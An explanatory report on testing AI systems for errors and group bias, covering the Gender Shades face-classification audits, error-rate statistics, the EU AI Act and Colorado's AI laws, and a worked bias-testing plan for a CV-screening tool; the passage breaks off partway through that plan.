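# Testing AI systems for limitations, group bias and failure modes as part of risk documentation

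## Why developers are asked to test what their systems get wrong

Limitation evaluation tests an AI system to find where, how often and for whom it fails. It complements the more familiar tests of how well a system can perform. Legislators, standards bodies and large buyers increasingly expect developers to do this testing and record the results. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires both for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring.

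In this field, a model is the trained component that turns an input into an output such as a label or a score. A system is the model plus everything around it, such as the camera, the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no, the screen, and the instructions to staff. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. A system can fail even when its model is good, and a provider's system can work for one deployer but fail for another.

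### The Gender Shades audit

In the spring of 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered online services that labelled a photographed face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often each service got the label wrong, and for whom. The two existing test sets the researchers examined were too unbalanced for this, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a research collection. So they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

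| Share of faces given the wrong label | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women (21.3% of the set) | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men (25.0%) | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women (23.3%) | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men (30.3%) | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

These were easy pictures, with steady light and people facing the camera, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs. They also checked whether poorer images from some African parliaments could explain the gap. South Africa's portraits were of good quality and covered the widest range of skin types, and within that subset all of Microsoft's errors were on images of darker-skinned women.

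Buolamwini and Gebru's audit did not establish what caused the failures. They suggested that skin colour might stand in for face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a follow-up by Muthukumar in which skin type itself had a minimal effect. A provider can warn customers about a failure before anyone understands its cause, but repairing it is harder without that understanding.

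When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies from the first audit had released new versions. Their error rates had fallen overall, and by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Public naming may have prompted the fixes, but this contrast is suggestive at best because there was no earlier measurement for Amazon or Kairos.

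A better score on one set of faces does not rule out group bias on another. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports much higher accuracy for darker-skinned women on the parliamentary portraits than in the original audit. But the same classifiers were still least accurate for African-American women on MORPH, a different collection of faces.

### How an average hides a failing group

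An overall error rate is a weighted sum: each group's error rate times that group's share of the test set. For Microsoft in 2017 the sum runs

0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% ≈ 6.3%.

In IJB-A, darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the subjects, darker-skinned men 16.0%, lighter-skinned women 20.2% and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. If the four groups' error rates stay the same but are weighted by these shares, Microsoft's overall error drops to 2.2% and IBM's drops from 12.1% to 5.1%, even though the software has not improved for anyone. This calculation assumes that each group's error rate would carry over to different photographs, which is generous. A tool could mislabel every darker-skinned woman in IJB-A and still reach 95.6% accuracy.

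### The confusion matrix and the rates built from it

An error can be a false positive or a false negative, and the two often harm different people. A confusion matrix counts them separately by sorting results into four cells. The matrix below shows results for Microsoft's tool on the 589 darker-skinned people in the portraits, with "woman" as the outcome to detect and counts calculated from the published percentages.

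| | Tool returned "female" | Tool returned "male" |
|---|---|---|
| 271 women | 215 true positives | 56 false negatives |
| 318 men | 19 false positives | 299 true negatives |

The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags, here 215 of 271, or 79%. The remaining 21% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, here 19 of 318, or 6%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 215 of 234, or 92%.

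Precision and the true positive rate are easy to mix up. Buolamwini and Gebru report the 79% as precision and the 92% as the true positive rate, but the counts match their overall error rates only if the two labels are swapped. The finding still holds, but the mistake is a good reason to check the denominator of any published rate.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome. Women are 46% of the darker-skinned people in the portraits. If the same tool were used on a crowd of 1,000 people that included only 50 women, it would correctly flag about 40 of the women and wrongly flag about 57 men, so its precision would fall to 41%. A provider who quotes precision from a balanced test set therefore tells a deployer little about how the tool will perform where the outcome is rare.

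Any such rate is an estimate from a sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For an error rate p measured on n people, it is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Microsoft's 20.8% error rate on 271 darker-skinned women has an interval of about 16% to 26%. IJB-A contained only 22 darker-skinned women, and the same error rate measured on them would have an interval of about 4% to 38%, which is too wide to distinguish a mild problem from a severe one.

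### Testing a capability and testing a limitation

A capability test shows whether a system can ever do a task, while a limitation test measures how often it fails, for whom and under what conditions. The same system can score near the top on the first and badly on the second. Current language models show this clearly because anyone can ask them the same question many times.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

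- the chance that at least one of four answers is right (the ceiling, pass@4) is 1 − C(6 − c, 4)/C(6, 4);
- the chance that all four are right (the floor, pass^4) is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4).

A model that gets five of six right has a ceiling of 100% and a floor of 33%. The researchers then made the floor stricter by grouping questions into families of four close variants and requiring all sixteen answers to be correct. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and solved at least one question in every family, but they averaged 85.8% on the stricter floor. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had a family ceiling of 98.8% and a floor of 18.6%. These figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong.

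The pattern of failure matters as well as the rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would answer a question correctly sixteen times in a row about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. A provider can document that kind of failure, and a deployer can work around it. Flash-Lite was often right on one run and wrong on the next, so a deployer has little choice but to check its answers. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, which helps show when they fail.

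In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They kept safety violations out of their overall score, arguing that averaging would hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

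Capability tests, which measure the best a model can do, are useful when the worry is that it could help someone build a weapon, since one success may be enough. For a tool that screens job applicants, its worst performance, and how much that varies across groups, matters more.

### Why the expectation falls on the developer

The most obvious reason is that the provider knows more about the system than anyone else. It chose the training data and the cut-offs, and it can run the system as often as it likes. Buolamwini and Gebru found no accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks in the documentation of the three face services. Microsoft warned in its documentation that its statistical methods "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms. A customer who wanted to know how accurate the services were for darker-skinned women would have had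 to test them, as the two researchers did. The people in the photographs were in a worse position than the customer, because they had not chosen the software.

A British police case shows why developers need to test for errors as well as capability. Police forces run around 25,000 searches a month on about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using a face-matching algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, reports that the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the database. The same tests found that in some circumstances it was more likely to include innocent people from certain groups in the results. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the false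 positive rate at a lower match setting was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. In 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, that means about 4 false matches for white subjects and 550 for Black subjects, a difference that the 99% figure does not show.

The database had included facial search since 2013, but the Home Office commissioned these tests only in late 2023. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of Britain's data protection regulator said that her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that forces had successfully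 argued against a corrective measure because it produced fewer potential suspects. A regulator that receives such evidence before release doesn't have to argue with users who already depend on the tool.

Some of the harm is also hard to reverse. An arrest can still affect a person after the police admit the mistake, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software played a part. The Home Office relies on trained staff to check every match, but that safeguard works only if deployers understand the tool's limits. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage of an official inspection, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead requiring further enquiries. Others uploaded blurred images or pictures with several faces. Deployers need to know where not to use a system,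 and developers usually tell them in a model card, a short document listing uses, test results and known limits.

Buyers have begun to choose suppliers partly on test results. When the Home Office held a competition for a new national face-matching service, it judged bidders partly on how their algorithms performed in its own test environment.

### Objections and replies

Testing costs money, and finding failures in small groups costs more than finding an average. Estimating a 20% error rate to within two percentage points takes about 1,540 people in *each* group, more than the entire parliamentary test set. NIST, the US standards institute, acknowledges in its AI risk management playbook that every organisation has finite resources and advises spending them on the most material risks. Having the provider pay for testing is also economical, because one good test can serve a hundred deployers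 who would otherwise each run a worse one, though they would still need to check local conditions.

False assurance is, to my reading of the evidence above, a more serious worry than cost.

A weak test that looks official can be worse than none, because people stop asking questions. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) surveyed tools that governments and international bodies publish for measuring and reducing AI risks, and concluded that such tools can create a false sense of confidence unless someone evaluates the tools themselves. After the first audit of face services, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, while the independent re-test found 16.97%. Both figures were correct for what they measured, but IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. The remedy is to fix the conditions of a test in advance,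 publish them with the result and let outsiders repeat the test, though this adds to the cost.

Lawyers also object that a claimant can later use a written finding that a product fails more often for one group as evidence in court, so a cautious company may prefer not to test. Fixing the problem carries some legal risk too. US law restricts both disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. NIST notes that some methods of reducing bias rely on demographic information and could be in tension with the restriction on disparate treatment.

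Not testing gives a company little legal protection, because disparate impact depends on a practice's effect, and outsiders can often measure that effect, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with ordinary customer access. If a company tests its system and repairs the failures it finds, the record can help show that it took care. The record is a much greater risk to a company that leaves a known failure in place, but a company that objects to testing for that reason is objecting to being held accountable. While testing is voluntary, a provider that looks for failures exposes itself to more legal risk than a rival that does not. Requiring every provider to test would remove most of that rival's advantage.

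## What laws require developers to test and record

In 2024 the European Union and the US state of Colorado both passed laws that required developers to look for bias in AI systems that help make decisions about people. The EU later kept most of its testing duties but postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Colorado postponed its law, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law, which applies from January 2027, requires developers to disclose the limitations they know of but does not require them to test for bias.

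### From risk management to declared accuracy

The EU AI Act's testing duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses are in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system can also be high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and people's safety depends on it. The European Commission's website has a page on each duty: *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 10* on data, *Article 13* on information for deployers, *Article 15* on accuracy and robustness, and *Annex IV* on the contents of the technical documentation.

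Risk management comes first and continues throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and later adds risks found through monitoring. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Misuse is foreseeable if predictable human behaviour could lead to it. A provider should expect misuse like that of the British investigators who uploaded blurred pictures to a face-matching tool.

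The provider must next remove or reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual when it could feasibly fix the problem. Two limits weaken this duty. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" without setting a scale for that judgement or specifying who makes it. Initially, the provider will make that judgement.

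Providers must test a system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit its intended purpose. A threshold sets what counts as passing, for example that a hiring tool may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants. Defining it early matters because a provider that has already seen its results can usually find a measure that makes them look good.

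Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must take measures against the biases it finds and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and reflect the place and setting of use, so a provider that trained a tool on applicants in one country must check whether they resemble applicants in another country where the tool will be used. A company that examined the face benchmark IJB-A would have had to record its shortage of darker-skinned women. For systems built without training, such as a scoring formula written by hand, the duty covers only the testing data. Article 4a lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this work under strict conditions.

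Balanced data can still produce a system that errs more often for one group, so the results need checking too. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy that the provider measured and that the deployer can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. They must also give the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". The Article does not define when that is, so a provider with poor results for one group has some room to argue for leaving them out.

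Under Article 15, the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that its biased outputs become data it later learns from. For example, if a tool sends more patrols to one district, officers will record more crime there, and the tool may then learn to send still more.

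### What the technical documentation must contain

Article 11 requires the provider to gather its evidence in technical documentation, which it keeps for the authorities. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, several of which deal directly with limitations and bias.

| Subject | What the provider must record |
|---|---|
| Test procedures | The data used and its main characteristics; the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts |
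| Proof of testing | Test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible |
| Accuracy | The overall level to expect, and the degrees of accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the system will be used |
| Unintended outcomes | Those the provider can foresee, and the sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights and of discrimination |
| Choice of metrics | Why the performance metrics suit this particular system |
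| Trade-offs | Any decision to trade one legal requirement against another in the design |
| Changes | What the provider altered over the system's life, and its plan for monitoring after release |

The entry on accuracy is stricter than its counterpart in the instructions for use. The whole list applies only "as applicable", but the entry itself omits the counterpart's qualifier "when appropriate". An authority may therefore see group results that the deployer never receives. The signature and date show who signed for each result and when, which helps an inspector establish whether the provider tested the version it sold, but they don't show whether the test was good.

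Annex IV also lets the provider choose which groups to report, and that choice can hide a failure just as an average can. In the 2017 face audit, Microsoft's error rate works out at about 11% for all women and about 13% for all darker-skinned people. A file with only those two figures would report accuracy for specific groups but omit the 20.8% error rate for darker-skinned women.

The 2026 amendments simplify the documentation duties for small and medium-sized enterprises and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This saves these companies work but makes their tools somewhat harder for others to check later, even though a small company's hiring tool can reject as many people as a large company's.

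### No metric and no threshold

None of these provisions specifies how to measure accuracy or bias, or how much error is acceptable. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define its terms. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the right level of accuracy on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

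Suppose a provider tests a hiring tool on 1,000 qualified applicants, 900 of them under 50 and 100 older. The tool wrongly rejects 45 of the younger applicants (5%) and 25 of the older ones (25%), or 7% overall. It passes if the provider's criterion was an overall false negative rate below 10%, but fails if the criterion was a gap of at most five percentage points between age groups, because the gap is 20 points. The provider could have set either criterion before the test. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that will police the Act, can dispute whether the overall rate is a suitable criterion for a hiring tool, but they cannot enforce the duty until it applies.

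The Act lets the provider choose both the measure and the pass mark, and there are good reasons for this. The same Articles govern credit scores, exam marking and medical devices, and a missed tumour and a wrongly refused loan call for different measures. A number written into law would also soon be out of date, and some companies would stop improving once they reached it. But the provider has a product to sell, so it may choose measures that suit it. The best check on this in the Act is probably the duty to explain in the file why the metrics are appropriate, though that depends on an authority reading the file and having the expertise to object.

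Technical standards should narrow the choice. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, cites a European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as a main reference but describes it as still in development.

### Vulnerable groups and the deployer's assessment

Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". It does not name the other groups, but two other provisions give some guidance. Article 5 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Article 7 sets out criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list, including whether people are in a vulnerable position towards the deployer, for instance because of status, authority or knowledge. Under Article 7's criterion, a job applicant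 may be vulnerable simply because the employer has more power and information. A provider that tests only for age and disability would miss this kind of vulnerability, although it is hard to see what a test for it would measure.

The Act separately requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess any system on the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure. Banks and insurers must do so when they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A private employer that screens applicants with AI is therefore usually exempt, even though hiring is on the list.

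Before first use, the deployer describes

- the process in which it will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and updates the assessment when circumstances change. This list does not require the deployer to run a test. The deployer assesses the risks to each group using the information the provider supplied under Article 13. If the provider decided that results for older women were not "appropriate" to include, a city council will assess the risk to older women without those results. The deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Since July 2026, it can refer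 to or reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*.

Deployers will have to use an official form for fundamental rights impact assessments. The Commission published a draft with an explanatory notice on 16 November 2026 and announced it in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, wrote the form with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the structure of Article 27. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the form on their own systems. These trials could show whether providers give deployers enough information to answer the questions.

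Critics doubt that a better form will be enough. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards and calls for active participation in the assessments. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether the assessment protects people adequately, focusing on vulnerability and overlapping traits. National governments may be able to act on such criticism. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that member states may exceed for public bodies, whereas the provider's duties are fully harmonised so that products can circulate freely. If that is right, a country could demand a more rigorous assessment from its own welfare agency but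 not better tests from the company that supplies the software.

### The European timetable

Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The deployer's impact assessment is also required from 2 December 2027.

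The legislators said they delayed the Act's testing duties mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise providers. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. A company that designs its tests before the standard exists may well have to repeat them. But the delay leaves applicants, borrowers and patients without the protection of those duties for longer, and the Omnibus contains no interim duty to test.

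A grace period extends this further. If a provider has lawfully placed at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could stay on sale without an Annex IV file. A significant design change ends the exemption, which gives providers a reason to put off substantial repairs. Since most software changes often, the exemption may prove short for many products.

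The Commission may also limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to AI in products where product law already gives equal or better protection. It must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Machinery is now entirely outside the main regime, and its own safety law will include equivalent AI requirements by August 2028.

### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), it required risk management programmes, annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, disability, race or sex. It also required developers to document for deployers how they had evaluated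 a system for performance and mitigation of discrimination, which they could hardly do honestly without testing it.

Businesses objected to the breadth of the risk management and assessment duties (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 while Governor Jared Polis convened a working group on a replacement. Supporters of the resulting bill, Senate Bill 26-189, told a committee that it reflected six months of work by a rare mix of stakeholders (Reed Smith, *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced the bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

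The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. From 1 January 2027 a developer must give each deployer

- a general statement of intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate ones;
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them;
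- known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the system;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers.

The developer must also tell deployers about material updates and keep its records, including version identifiers and change logs, for at least three years. The law does not require accuracy figures, results by group or signed reports. When a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain within 30 days what role the technology played and, on request, offer a human review to the extent commercially reasonable.

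The law requires developers to disclose only known limitations, so a developer that has never measured its error rate for older applicants does not have to disclose that the rate is high. Companies that look for failures therefore remain at a disadvantage. Still, disclosure costs little, and it gives a deployer something to ask about before it buys.

Liability partly offsets this weakness by giving careful companies a reason to test. Senate Bill 26-189 confirms that both developers and deployers can face claims under state anti-discrimination law, with fault divided between them. It also voids contract terms that would make one party liable for the other's discrimination. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for, and complying with the disclosure duties is not a defence. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination will have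 no right under this law to see test results. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation.

The new duties also do not apply to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration supervises, or to most uses by health organisations covered by federal privacy law, except in employment. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing ban on unfair discrimination by algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. New York City's hiring law instead relies on outside bias audits.

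### The dispute over Colorado's draft rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. An interim draft of 6 October 2026 drew objections from both sides. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that promise would not bind it later.

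The most important dispute for testing is over which systems the law covers. The draft presumes that a tool's output materially influenced a decision if the output concerns the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision agrees with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently, and will do so more often when the tool is more accurate. The objection is fair, but only the deployer, not an outsider, can tell whether the reviewer agreed independently or deferred to the tool. The draft lets the deployer rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. Without a presumption like this, an employer could escape the law by having an employee approve every score.

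EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, and two other advocacy groups called the draft a positive step but warned that deployers could use several of its provisions to avoid responsibility.

### The federal case against state bias rules

The federal government also opposed Colorado's law. In his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, President Trump objected to a patchwork of fifty regimes and singled out Colorado, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results to avoid a different impact on protected groups. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the 2024 law, and the Justice Department intervened, as LawFuel reports. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April while the case continued, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The court's order did not settle whether a state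 may require developers to prevent discriminatory outcomes, and Colorado replaced the law less than three weeks later.

The federal campaign against state AI laws continued after Colorado repealed the ban it had originally targeted. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned that ban.

Defenders of such rules can answer that Colorado's 2024 law covered only discrimination that was already illegal, and that a company can often reduce bias by making its system more accurate, as Microsoft did with its face software after the 2017 audit. The federal objection is stronger against rules that compare how often a tool selects people from each group. If the groups differ in the outcome the tool predicts, a developer may be able to equalise selection rates only by changing correct predictions. Whether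 a bias rule conflicts with accuracy therefore depends on how it measures bias, and Colorado's 2024 law, like the EU Act, did not prescribe a measure.

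## Turning a legal duty into a test plan

At the European Commission's request, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical standards that should narrow a provider's choice of measures and pass marks. They work through a joint committee called JTC 21. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows this "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers.

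Two draft standards matter most for testing. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, May 2026) describes a process for managing risk. Its companion on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). Both could still change, and following a draft does not give a provider a presumption of compliance, but they show the steps a provider will probably have to take. Suppose a company plans to sell a tool that reads CVs for customer-service jobs and recommends whom to interview.

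### Purpose, misuse and the people affected

The provider starts with the intended purpose, which under prEN 18228 covers the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the provider limits the CV tool to customer-service jobs in the instructions but promises better hiring "for every role" in the brochure, it has to test the tool on engineers and nurses or change the brochure.

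Foreseeable misuse can be deliberate or accidental, and it can result from a connection to other software. An employer might link the CV tool to its applicant database and automatically reject everyone below a set score, although the instructions require a recruiter to read every CV. The provider therefore needs to know how often the tool's recommendations are wrong, as well as how often recruiters catch the mistakes.

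The workbook in *Algorithmic bias risk management* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025), written for Estonia's justice ministry, gives teams a form for this stage. The team first fills in a "system passport" with the exact version, the organisations responsible, the system's goals and the people it affects. It then describes a usage scenario for each significant model, including whether staff think about the machine's recommendation or simply confirm it. The workbook advises teams to start before many features are decided, because changes are cheaper then.

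The list of affected people should extend beyond the tool's users. For the CV tool, it would include recruiters, applicants and perhaps all older jobseekers in a town where the main employers buy the same product.

### The bias profile

The provider next identifies hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. The CV tool might have learned from past hiring records to favour recent qualifications. An applicant with thirty years' experience and an old diploma then gets a low score, and a recruiter who reads only the top of the list never sees her CV. Tracing these steps shows the provider where to measure, in this case at the score and at the recruiter's decision.

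For bias, prEN 18283 requires the provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These include sex, ethnic origin, language, disability and age. The provider then chooses and justifies a metric for each risk and fixes its error tolerances before testing. These choices form a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation. Part of the profile for the CV tool might look like this:

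| Risk | Group | Measure | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool undervalues older qualifications | Applicants aged 50 or over | Share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, compared with younger applicants | A gap of at most 5 percentage points, and at most 15% in either group |
| The tool treats a career break as a weakness | Parents and people who have been ill | Share of recommendations that change when testers add a one-year break to a CV | At most 2% |
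| The tool marks down unusual phrasing | Applicants writing in a second language | Share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, compared with native speakers | A gap of at most 5 percentage points |

The provider has to justify each measure because the same results can look fair on one and unfair on another. Napolitano imagines 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified people in one and 20 in the other. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it recommends 45 people from the first and only 24 from the second. Of the people it recommends, 89% are qualified in the first group and 67% in the second. According to the draft, a provider cannot optimise every bias metric at once.

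Wrongful rejection is a sensible measure for the CV tool because the main harm is that a qualified person loses the chance of an interview. But testers must first decide who is qualified, and if they rely on past hiring decisions, they may build into the test the same prejudice it is meant to detect.

The provider also needs to justify the tolerance. With a five-point gap, the tool wrongly rejects 50 more of every 1,000 qualified older applicants than it would if it treated them like younger ones. The 15% ceiling keeps the provider from closing the gap by rejecting more young people. The provider sets both limits itself. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228 requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but, like the Act, sets no acceptable level.

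### Why the criteria come before the results

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways of fitting a fairness claim to results already known, and demonstrates both on real datasets. An analyst can add or drop sensitive traits until the system looks fair, or keep the traits and search for a metric on which it looks fair. In Napolitano's example, a company could truthfully report only the equal error rates and omit that the tool recommended almost twice as many people from one group. A reader of the final report cannot tell whether the company chose that metric for a good reason or because it made the tool look fair. A dated bias profile makes this much easier to check.

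Choosing among models can mislead even an honest provider. Emily Black and colleagues call this "D-hacking". Suppose a provider trains 20 versions of the CV tool, and each has a true gap exactly at the tolerance and a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Results from versions tested on the same applicants are correlated, so the real figure would be lower. But the provider would still be likely to pick a version that did better in the test than it will in use.

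Providers need not train fewer versions. In US disparate impact law, a less discriminatory alternative is a policy that reduces disparities while meeting the same business needs, and several researchers argue that companies should actively search for such models. Sceptics reply that the search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) provides a procedure that lets a company show it has searched enough.

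The remedy is to use separate data for the final test. Laufer and Raghavan (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, found that formal definitions of a less discriminatory model run into fundamental problems when no data has been held back for the comparison. The provider can compare all 20 versions on one set of applicants, choose the best, and then run the official test on applicants whose data was not used to build or choose it.

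### The test plan and the log

In prEN 18228, a test plan is a written document that describes the objectives of the testing and the means and schedule for achieving them. It goes into the risk management file. For the age risk, the provider might write down that

- testers will use version 2.3 of the tool, with the score cut-off that employers will receive;
- they will draw 490 qualified applicants aged 50 or over and 490 younger ones from recent vacancies at several employers;
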